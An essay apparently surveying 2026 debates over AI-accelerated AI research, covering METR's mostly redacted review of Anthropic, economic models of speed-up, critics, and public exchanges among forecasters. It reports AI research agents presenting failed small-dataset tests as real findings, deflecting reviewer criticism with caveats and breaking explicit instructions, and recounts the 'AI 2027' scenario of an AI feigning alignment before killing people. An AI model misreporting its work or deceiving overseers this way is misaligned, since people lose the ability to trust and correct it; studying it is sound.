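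Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was removing information that could accelerate other AI developers. Partway through, it also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

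### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic had already published figures on how much of its work AI was doing. In May, as Salvaggio notes, it said Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged. According to an October securities filing, that share was above 90% in September, and each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Using ratings from its own models, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

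Even if all these figures are right, 45 times as much code came with only about twice as much progress. Code is one input to research, and a team can write much more of it without having better ideas to test. Todd extended the trend in Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. His extrapolation is about who does the work, so it gives little indication of how much faster the work would go.

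Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, summarizes the threshold in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). It is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI automation is a plausible cause.

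In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less definite in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

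### From doubled progress to ten times the labour

Cotra argued that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made Anthropic's researchers much more than twice as productive.

The first separates algorithms from computing power. Cotra treats a model's overall capability as the product of its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms, so their growth rates add. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to supply all the extra progress. If each used to supply half the progress, doubling the total rate would require algorithms to supply 1.5 times the old total, which means improving three times as fast as before. If algorithms used to supply two thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimated 2.5 to 3 times, then widened the range to 2 to 3 because METR was unsure how large the speed-up was and how much of it came from AI.

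In the second step, Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so research output is the square root of their product. If computing power for experiments follows its earlier trend, doubling output takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times, which gives her range of 4 to 9. The range would be 8 to 27 if labour had a weight of one third, and about 3 to 5 if it had a weight of two thirds. METR also did not verify how Anthropic divides its computing power, so experiments may have received more of it than before.

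The third step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, and Anthropic's human workforce is still growing at about its old rate, so AI has to provide a larger and larger boost just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra guesses that the boost has reached about ten, though she calls this very uncertain. A boost of ten is as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day that passed outside the company. She stresses that this is more than a team of ten would achieve for each researcher, since ten people get much less than ten times as much done.

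The answer is very sensitive to METR's original estimate. The table shows the first two steps for several values of that estimate, assuming algorithms used to account for half of all progress.

| Speed-up in overall progress | Speed-up needed in algorithms | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (METR's low figure) | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 2 (METR's main estimate) | 3 | 9 |
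| 3 (METR's high figure) | 5 | 25 |

Cotra noted that Anthropic's staff say internal models make them about 12 times as productive, which is surprisingly close to her figure. But people are bad at judging how much AI models increase their productivity. In May, METR (2026) warned in its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report that its own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate survey answers on this question.

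Cotra then wrote that if the acceleration compounds, with better AI making researchers faster still, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Davidson, who had worked on several of the economic models, was more cautious. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) treats the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating.

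Davidson divides the feedback loop into three links: better models provide more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better models. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed. For the second link, the doubling is evidence against the view of some economists that extra labour would achieve almost nothing without extra computing power. But computing power could still become the bottleneck later, and he had always considered this the most plausible version of their view. He raised his estimate of the third link only a little, because some of the recent speed-up came from AI progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning. This also weakens Cotra's inference, because easier progress takes less labour.

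Davidson concluded that it "could go either way". He added that full automation would make progress two to three times faster even if it never accelerated further, and he thought people were not ready for even that speed-up.

### Other explanations for the bend

Some readers doubted that AI assistance explained Anthropic's faster progress. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of short posts, the LessWrong user nostalgebraist pointed out a very similar earlier speed-up. Progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time OpenAI introduced models trained to reason at length. That acceleration came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025. Each company had therefore sped up about twofold, once. Nobody credited AI coding agents for OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. Anthropic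 may simply have started large-scale reasoning training later.

This is a serious alternative. METR partly allowed for it by saying that other factors had influenced the start of the acceleration, but its reasons for thinking AI was now the main cause are redacted. If Anthropic was catching up on a training method, its progress should continue at the new pace or slow down, whereas if AI assistance is the cause, progress should get faster as the models improve.

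Others questioned the shape of the curve. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that the data also fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. A jump from building a bigger model happens once, so on this reading the lasting acceleration is smaller than METR's 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could show a jump at Mythos and no other change, but he thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out. If so, part of the case for a lasting acceleration rests on models that outsiders can't test.

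In November, OpenAI published a second measurement, the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5 on the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated from the data on 13 models that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Ordinary scaling laws would predict a slowdown.

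The figure of seven doesn't mean that AI made research seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming together at once. The steep fall could therefore reflect two years of human work and unused computing power taking effect within a few months. gw didn't claim to know this, but considered it the default explanation and thought METR should have discussed it. The explanation fits the timing well and implies that the fall should slow once OpenAI has caught up.

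Pretraining loss also leaves out anything a model gains from reinforcement learning, as Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published the company's loss curve on 4 December. The next day, METR researchers suggested why OpenAI's loss had broken with its trend while two broader capability indices had not. They hypothesized that models differ in how well they use extra output, according to the Swedish site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Until someone explains the gap, the loss curve is weak evidence that abilities in general have sped up as much.

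### Narayanan's distinctions

Narayanan had answered one version of the argument in a Substack note in late September, before METR published anything. He praised Anthropic for sharing its chart of research automation but thought the chart had led to wild speculation. He listed six things that people were conflating, even though evidence for one does not establish the next: delegating a task, automating a task, automating a whole process, faster progress, recursive self-improvement, and an intelligence explosion.

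His first example was software, where a year earlier many people had expected output to explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many teams have since reached that point. They release products somewhat faster, but Narayanan saw no clear improvement for users, and companies still need programmers. He expected a similar result in research. He also argued that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse, because researchers who use similar models may have similar ideas.

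METR's assessment bears most directly on the step from automation to faster progress. METR found faster progress at Anthropic, at least on well-specified tasks, and judged that automation was the main cause. Narayanan could reply that benchmark scores are not real progress, which he thinks becomes clear only in retrospect. This objection has some merit, but it makes his position hard to test in time, because if nobody can measure real progress until years later, no measurement could warn people that an explosion had started.

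Narayanan also noted that the highest level of automation on Anthropic's chart was still at 0%. He predicted that even if AI did every task that people can specify, progress would not suddenly jump, because people would still do the essential but hard-to-define work between tasks. He welcomed this human bottleneck because it gives people many chances to see what AI is doing and intervene. He thought it would be better to regulate closed loops without people, which would remove those chances, than to limit computing power.

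This is close to what many risk researchers want. They disagree with him mainly about whether the bottleneck will last. A company racing its competitors has a strong reason to remove any step where its AI has to wait for a person, and METR's findings suggest that progress can double while people are still involved.

### Redactions, money and the share sale

Salvaggio published his critique on 17 November, days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, with the company aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. He objected to the term "recursive self-improvement", asking what the "self" is. In practice, companies replace human judgment with an automatic signal for one task at a time, and someone still has to choose the signal. He compared a system that is fed only its own output to a microphone picking up its own speaker, which produces noise instead of a better signal.

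The comparison doesn't work for tasks where a test or a proof checker provides information from outside the model. Salvaggio accepts that training on such tasks has made models much better at code and mathematics. He argues more convincingly that success on tasks a computer can grade does not show that models are gaining the other abilities research requires. METR didn't report which tests went into its index, so readers can't judge how much of research the tests cover.

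Salvaggio described the METR report as commissioned by Anthropic. METR says it took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticizes redactions, so it has an incentive to stay on good terms with them.

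METR's record suggests it is willing to disagree with Anthropic in public. In its May review, METR said that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, and that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". If Anthropic had only wanted to impress investors before its share sale, it would have had little reason to tell the public in August that the speed-up was below 2 when it was less certain of this in its private report. Still, Anthropic decided which evidence the public could see just before asking people to buy its shares, and a fast-improving product attracts investors.

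### How quickly can anyone check AI research?

Patel, who had moderated the debate between Hotz and Yudkowsky, changed his mind in the autumn of 2026 about how soon superintelligence would arrive. Earlier that year he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he writes that AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away and possibly only a couple of months. He expects such AI to lead to AI that matches the best experts in every field by 2030.

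Patel's argument starts from mathematics, where AI improved extremely fast because a computer can check the answers. He thinks AI research is similar. He does not think today's systems are broadly capable. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) gives the example of GPT-6, which can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos. But if AI becomes very good at AI research in particular, he thinks it could fit as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6 into a single year, and the resulting systems would be good at other things too.

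A critic, Cindy Wu, objected that someone has to define a measure before AI can improve on it, and that turning vague goals into measures that can't be gamed is most of the work. Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as loss on text that a model hasn't seen, how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and whether an AI trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He added that improvements to learning methods tend to be general. For example, researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it also worked for images.

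Wu had also said that making the data is the hard part. Patel cited a study he had paid for, in which the Princeton student Jerry Han compared datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did, which seems to support Wu's point. But the data improved mostly through filtering and generating synthetic text, and people who know only machine learning can do both. This answer is reasonable for pretraining but weaker for later training, where companies may need experts to say what a good legal argument or experiment looks like. Public pretraining datasets wouldn't show that need.

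Even a result that can be checked may take a long time to check. Loss is quick to calculate once a model exists, but the model has to be trained first, and the largest training runs can take months. Small runs are faster, but their results don't always hold at full size. Loss is also an imperfect measure of ability. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z.

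The best test so far of AI on research that a computer can't grade came out in August. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet made public, so the agent couldn't look up the answers. Those researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agent's results as if they were conference submissions. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

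The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which had done best in trial runs. For each paper, it had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, extra computing power for experiments, and full internet access. It handled all the engineering without human help, but the graders rejected both papers.

| | First paper | Second paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
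| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

The agents began well, with ideas close to the original authors' ideas. They then tested them on small or made-up datasets and presented the failures as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course again. They asked other AI systems to review their drafts dozens of times. Those reviews raised many of the problems the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They also broke explicit instructions, including the length limit.

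Six days is much less time than the original authors had, so a person might also have failed. But the agents finished hours early and used less than half of their model budget. A second test on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own software, produced nearly all the same failures.

The study covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledged these problems, but thought the papers were clearly poor and released material so that others could judge. The more important limitation is that companies have since released stronger models. Narayanan, a co-author, wrote in September that AI might soon overcome the weaknesses the study found, and chose not to rely on them in his note.

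The shadow evaluations and METR's assessment are compatible. METR also found that AI could not yet do the most important parts of research alone. Agents that do the engineering while people choose the questions and notice dead ends could still double a company's pace. For Patel's forecast to come true, agents would have to learn to do those things too, which he thinks could happen within months. Repeating the shadow evaluations with new papers and the latest models would be a cheap way to find out whether it does, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to run more of them.

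### Whose forecasts failed

The speed-up surprised people who worry about AI as well as skeptics. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz was surprised that so many people had not expected the result, because Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times about six weeks earlier.

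It also casts doubt on the joint statement in which *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* agreed that partly automated research would not speed up progress dramatically. If "dramatically" means a factor of two, as it does in Anthropic's safety policy, METR's main estimate contradicts the statement, though its figure of 1.4 for all developers does not.

Several people then brought their forecasts forward. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, who argued for a slow takeoff in 2021, now says AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause. Others changed theirs less. In late November, Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, while the AI researcher Ege Erdil put it at about 20%, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil's median date for full automation is still 2040.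 Both thought even the lower probability called for serious planning.

### Arguing from evidence that few people can see

Nobody outside METR and Anthropic can check the claim that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. By contrast, anyone could download the code for the *AI 2027* model and confirm the mistakes titotal found in it. If nostalgebraist's explanation of the acceleration is wrong, the redacted evidence may show why, but METR can't publish it. Even Cotra, who works at METR, had to base her argument on the redacted report.

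Seeing the redacted evidence would not settle the matter either. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. This uncertainty is a reason for more people to see the evidence, because outsiders might think of explanations that neither group considered.

Anthropic has a reasonable argument for secrecy. If the evidence shows which methods made its research faster, publishing it could speed up every other company, which people who fear an intelligence explosion would not want. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell how much of the redaction serves each purpose. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company. That could let lawmakers see the full report without giving it to Anthropic's competitors, though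 researchers on both sides would still be arguing over the redacted version.

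## Pinker, Alexander and the choice of format in 2026

While METR's researchers were still at Anthropic, Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander began a public argument that was partly about what form it should take. Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, had been skeptical of AI catastrophe since his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). Alexander had helped write *AI 2027*. On 20 September 2026, Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had spent long enough calling people like him paranoid and preposterous, and offered to debate him "anywhere, anytime".

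Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), published in the online magazine Quillette. Alexander answered on his blog on 6 October with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). Pinker's next reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), came out in Quillette on 23 November and takes nearly an hour to read.

### What a debate is for

Alexander had proposed a formal debate with an audience vote and, by Pinker's account, money at stake. Pinker called such debates a spectator sport. He said they reduce a complex issue to two sides, reward clever lines, bring out the psychology of dominance, and depend on who turns up to watch. He had taken part in only one, with the writer Matt Ridley against Malcolm Gladwell and Alain de Botton. Gladwell opened by calling Pinker's hair effeminate. Pinker's side won, but he did not find the event edifying. He liked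 the idea of betting, but thought people should bet on verifiable predictions, not on which speaker an audience will prefer.

The Munk Debate supports Pinker's objection, since its three-point swing could have resulted from who happened to answer an email. Alexander agreed that live debates are confrontational and bad for finding the truth. He said he had proposed one because California law does not allow him to challenge Pinker to a duel. He wanted to read Pinker's own words aloud, ask "Really?" after each sentence, and watch him squirm.

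This is a joke, but an awkward question is harder to ignore in front of an audience than in writing. Squirming is poor evidence, though, because a speaker may look uncomfortable after forgetting what he wrote in 2019, while a more practised one may stay calm and be wrong. Alexander could also compare Pinker's old statements with later events in writing, which he then did.

### What intelligence is, and whether it has a limit

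In the first of the four arguments in his letter, Pinker objected to treating intelligence as a quantity of power that one can extrapolate from animals to dull people, smart people, AI, and finally an omniscient superintelligence. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Chollet started from much the same view in 2017.

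Alexander replied that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point these systems will surpass humans in intelligence. He said his argument did not depend on anything more philosophical than that.

Alexander also went through Pinker's forecasts. In 2022 the two had joined a long discussion with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Marcus had noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed at simple sums, such as how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then another. Alexander expected larger models to stop making such mistakes, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 could do the sums. In 2023 Pinker noted that chatbots couldn't work out that a person who was alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he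 doubted that AI would "improve exponentially".

Pinker's record is bad, which counts against his habit of inferring lasting limits from a current model's mistakes. But Alexander slightly overstates how bad it is when he says that Pinker found it implausible at each stage that AI would get any more intelligent. Doubting exponential improvement is different from doubting any improvement, and whether progress looks exponential depends on the scale used.

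Alexander then turned to *g*, a subject Pinker has written about. Psychologists use the term for the pattern that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. Alexander cited studies that found something similar in rats, in primates and across animal species. He added that the AI models that translate best also write the best sonnets and forecast politics best, often without special training in those skills.

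This shows that AI abilities tend to rise together, which is enough for his argument. It doesn't show that they rise to the same level. Suppose three generations of a model score 30, 60 and 90 out of 100 on translation, and 1, 2 and 3 on editing video. The two skills are perfectly correlated, so a single factor explains all the scores, but the newest model can still barely edit video. Pinker can therefore be right that every system has strengths and weaknesses even if Alexander is right that the next one will be more intelligent. For safety, the useful question is which abilities an AI would need to be dangerous, and it can't be answered from *g*.

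Alexander's argument doesn't require AI to be omniscient, so Pinker's objection that intelligence can't grow without limit attacks a claim Alexander doesn't make. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but says nobody has a compelling argument for putting the ceiling at today's level or just below the human one. Yudkowsky had given Chollet the same answer, and it works against Pinker too.

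Pinker's point about observation and experiment is stronger, and comparing versions of GPT doesn't answer it. The need for observation and experiment, like the bottlenecks Narayanan and Kapoor describe, limits how quickly an AI more intelligent than people could turn its intelligence into power over the world. It gives no reason to think that such an AI is impossible.

### Whether intelligence brings a drive to dominate

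Pinker's answer to stories of AI takeover dates from *Enlightenment Now*, where he argued that human intelligence comes with a hunger for status and power because it evolved through competition. Intelligence on its own, he argued, is the ability to find the means to a goal and doesn't supply the goal. In the 2022 discussion he mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop an alpha male's lust for domination. Four days after his November essay, he discussed the subject again on the podcast of Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine. The notes for the episode, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (2026), begin with the question of whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power.

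The writer Hollis Robbins judged the exchange in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand in a satirical letter, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026). According to Robbins, Alexander believes that a machine can end up with goals its builders never intended. Her Rand accepts this for the sake of argument, because people also generalize wrongly and find shortcuts to rewards. She insists that a machine wants nothing, but Alexander's case doesn't require a machine to want anything.

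Pinker denies that intelligence creates ambition, while Alexander claims that building an AI can give it the wrong goals, and both could be right. To answer Alexander, Pinker would have to show that training can't do to an AI what evolution did to people. That is hard to assume, because developers reward models for results and then discover what else the models have learned, as they did with emergent misalignment. Alexander, in turn, has to show that an AI with a wrong goal would try to take control, and not just be a bad product. AI experts are split almost evenly on whether it would.

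Pinker and Alexander come closest to disputing a single claim when they discuss AI's physical dependence on people. According to Robbins, Pinker thinks AI's need for chips and electricity supplied by people protects against catastrophe, while Alexander expects people to hand over control of that supply. Pinker's November essay opens with the bad ending of *AI 2027*, in which people lose this protection. The AI behaves well until its makers think they have solved alignment, so that its goals match theirs. It then covers the land with factories and solar panels, and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

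Pinker is right about the present, since AI can't run without power stations and chip factories staffed by people. Alexander's prediction is about what people will choose to do later, when letting AI run them is cheaper. This disagreement is more useful than the one about the nature of intelligence, because outsiders could track how much the supply of power and chips still depends on human workers.

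### How far anyone can predict disaster

One of Pinker's two objections to forecasts of catastrophe is about their reasoning. In *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), a passage that the economics blog Marginal Revolution published, he complained that people who worry about AI begin with a couple of assumptions and build a chain of abstract reasoning, adding "one dubious assumption after another".

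A long chain of steps makes a conclusion less likely, but length alone doesn't make its probability negligible. If seven independent steps each have an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 21%. At 50% each, it is below 1%. Pinker therefore has to say which steps are dubious and how dubious they are. He does this in his arguments about ambition and about chips and electricity, but not in his general complaint about chains.

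Pinker also objects to Alexander's numbers. He notes that Alexander has put the probability of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three, and remarks that this makes it more likely than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028. He calls such figures "moods with decimal points". Robbins quotes the phrase with approval, although her Rand gives Alexander a point for defending calculation.

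Pinker and Alexander contradict each other here, and Pinker is partly right. Nobody can check a person's record at forecasting human extinction, so nobody can know whether an estimate of 25% is any good. But the same is true of low estimates. Pinker stands by his claim that most of the doomsday scenarios are preposterous, which is also a judgment of probability, though he gives no number for others to criticize. Alexander's range is also too wide for anyone to accuse him of false precision.

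Pinker handles the dates less carefully. He remarks that Alexander has given no date for extinction, but then points out that 2027, which *AI 2027* gave as the most likely year, was about six weeks away. In the scenario, AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, and the passage at the top of Pinker's own essay puts the killing in mid-2030.

### What each said about the other's conduct

Alexander accused Pinker of making, or helping to spread, the claims that people fear AI because they are male and that they can't be trusted because of their "unconventional lifestyles". Pinker apologized for any unintended offence. He said he had never publicly criticized Alexander, called Alexander's integrity inspiring, and asked him not to confuse an attack on an idea with an attack on a person. Alexander accepted that Pinker's letter was reasonable and charitable and felt "a little bad" about the podcasters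 pestering Pinker to accept the challenge, but he still called Pinker's public writing on AI dishonorable.

Pinker's distinction is a good one, but he hasn't always observed it. In the 2023 passage he commented on the affiliations of those worried about AI as well as their views, writing that they shared "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities.

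Alexander had changed his standards too. In an older essay, quoted on the web page of quotations *Steven Pinker*, he advised readers who had lost respect for Pinker over AI to treat Pinker as a "black box" that sometimes produces ideas, and to judge each idea separately instead of thinking about respect. That approach is better than a duel, at least for anyone who wants to know whether Pinker's arguments are right.

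### Yudkowsky and Irving raise their hands

A month before Alexander's challenge, Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Irving had tried a different way of arguing in person: a 90-minute debate at ILIAD III, an AI alignment conference. Irving is chief scientist at Resolution, a new AI safety organization, and used to work at the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI companies. *Transcript* (2026), by the LessWrong user gustaf, records the debate.

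Yudkowsky said they would try to resolve all their disagreements within the hour, and the audience laughed. He then proposed that they take turns stating beliefs of their own that they suspected the other might reject. After each one, the listener would show how strongly he disagreed by how high he held his hand. They would survey the whole field this way before examining any one topic in depth.

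Irving agreed, and Yudkowsky went first. He said he expected that current human institutions, or anything much like them, could not make superhuman AI safe. Irving put his hand at one height, corrected himself, and moved it to show strong disagreement, all less than a minute and a half into the event. In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky had needed four days of blog posts to get close to their central disagreement, and Hotz did not name what he thought was the crux of his debate with Yudkowsky until the day after it.

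They then discussed how Irving's organization was supposed to reduce the risk. They waited until after the survey to pick one subject to pursue at length, which was how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The order matters because the first topic in a debate often takes up all the time. A survey lets the speakers compare several disagreements before choosing one.

Because Yudkowsky and Irving both work on AI safety and know the technical vocabulary, neither had to explain why anyone would worry about AI. This made their task easier than Pinker and Alexander's.

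A raised hand shows how much two people disagree about a statement, but not whether the statement is a crux. It would not have shown, for example, that foom was a crux for Hotz but not for Yudkowsky. Speakers could raise their hands a second time to show how much each disagreement matters to their estimate of the risk, which would take only a few more minutes. Participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration answered more detailed questions about this.

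### Which faults the new formats repaired

The letters dealt best with Pinker's first complaint about live debates. Nobody had to vote for or against a motion, so Pinker could present four separate arguments and Alexander could quote them before replying. Alexander also had time to look up studies of animal intelligence and old statements by Pinker. The hand signals avoid a simple yes or no by allowing degrees of disagreement on many statements.

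The letters still contained clever lines and a contest for status. Pinker used Alexander's threat to ask "Really? Really?" as the heading above the *AI 2027* passage, the sort of reversal that wins applause on a stage. Alexander said he would move on from the arguments to "directly impugning your honor". The conference audience cheered Yudkowsky's first sentence, in which he introduced himself as a writer of Harry Potter fan fiction.

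An exchange of letters still has a self-selected audience. Two days before Pinker's letter, Quillette had published Zack Korman's *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (2026), which argued that the AI companies' fixation on "a coming machine god" was making ordinary security failures worse. Two days after Alexander's reply, Quillette's editor, Lehmann, published the interview *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (2026). Alexander wrote for the subscribers to his own blog. Each man's readers could follow a link to the other side, but they started with the writer they already preferred. An audience at an alignment conference is no more representative.

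The letters also got longer and broader. Pinker's first took eight minutes to read and his second 52, and the second's subtitle adds consciousness, altruism and rationality. The two men were soon arguing about whether machines can suffer, a concern that Pinker called "depraved", according to Robbins. She complained that readers would see a frightened man and a calm man and have little idea what they disagreed about. In her reading, both think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it. That agreement is shaky, because she reports that Alexander would want a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours if alignment research fails. A survey at the start might have shown them this in a few minutes.

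Neither format requires anyone to make a prediction, though Pinker had asked for bets on things people can verify. Kokotajlo and Erdil came closer to this on Patel's podcast on 27 November. Patel had expected a debate, but they agreed about much more than he had thought. They disagreed about the odds of an intelligence explosion, how well future AIs would treat people, and how much it means that current ones mostly seem nice. They finished with forecasts for 2027. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.
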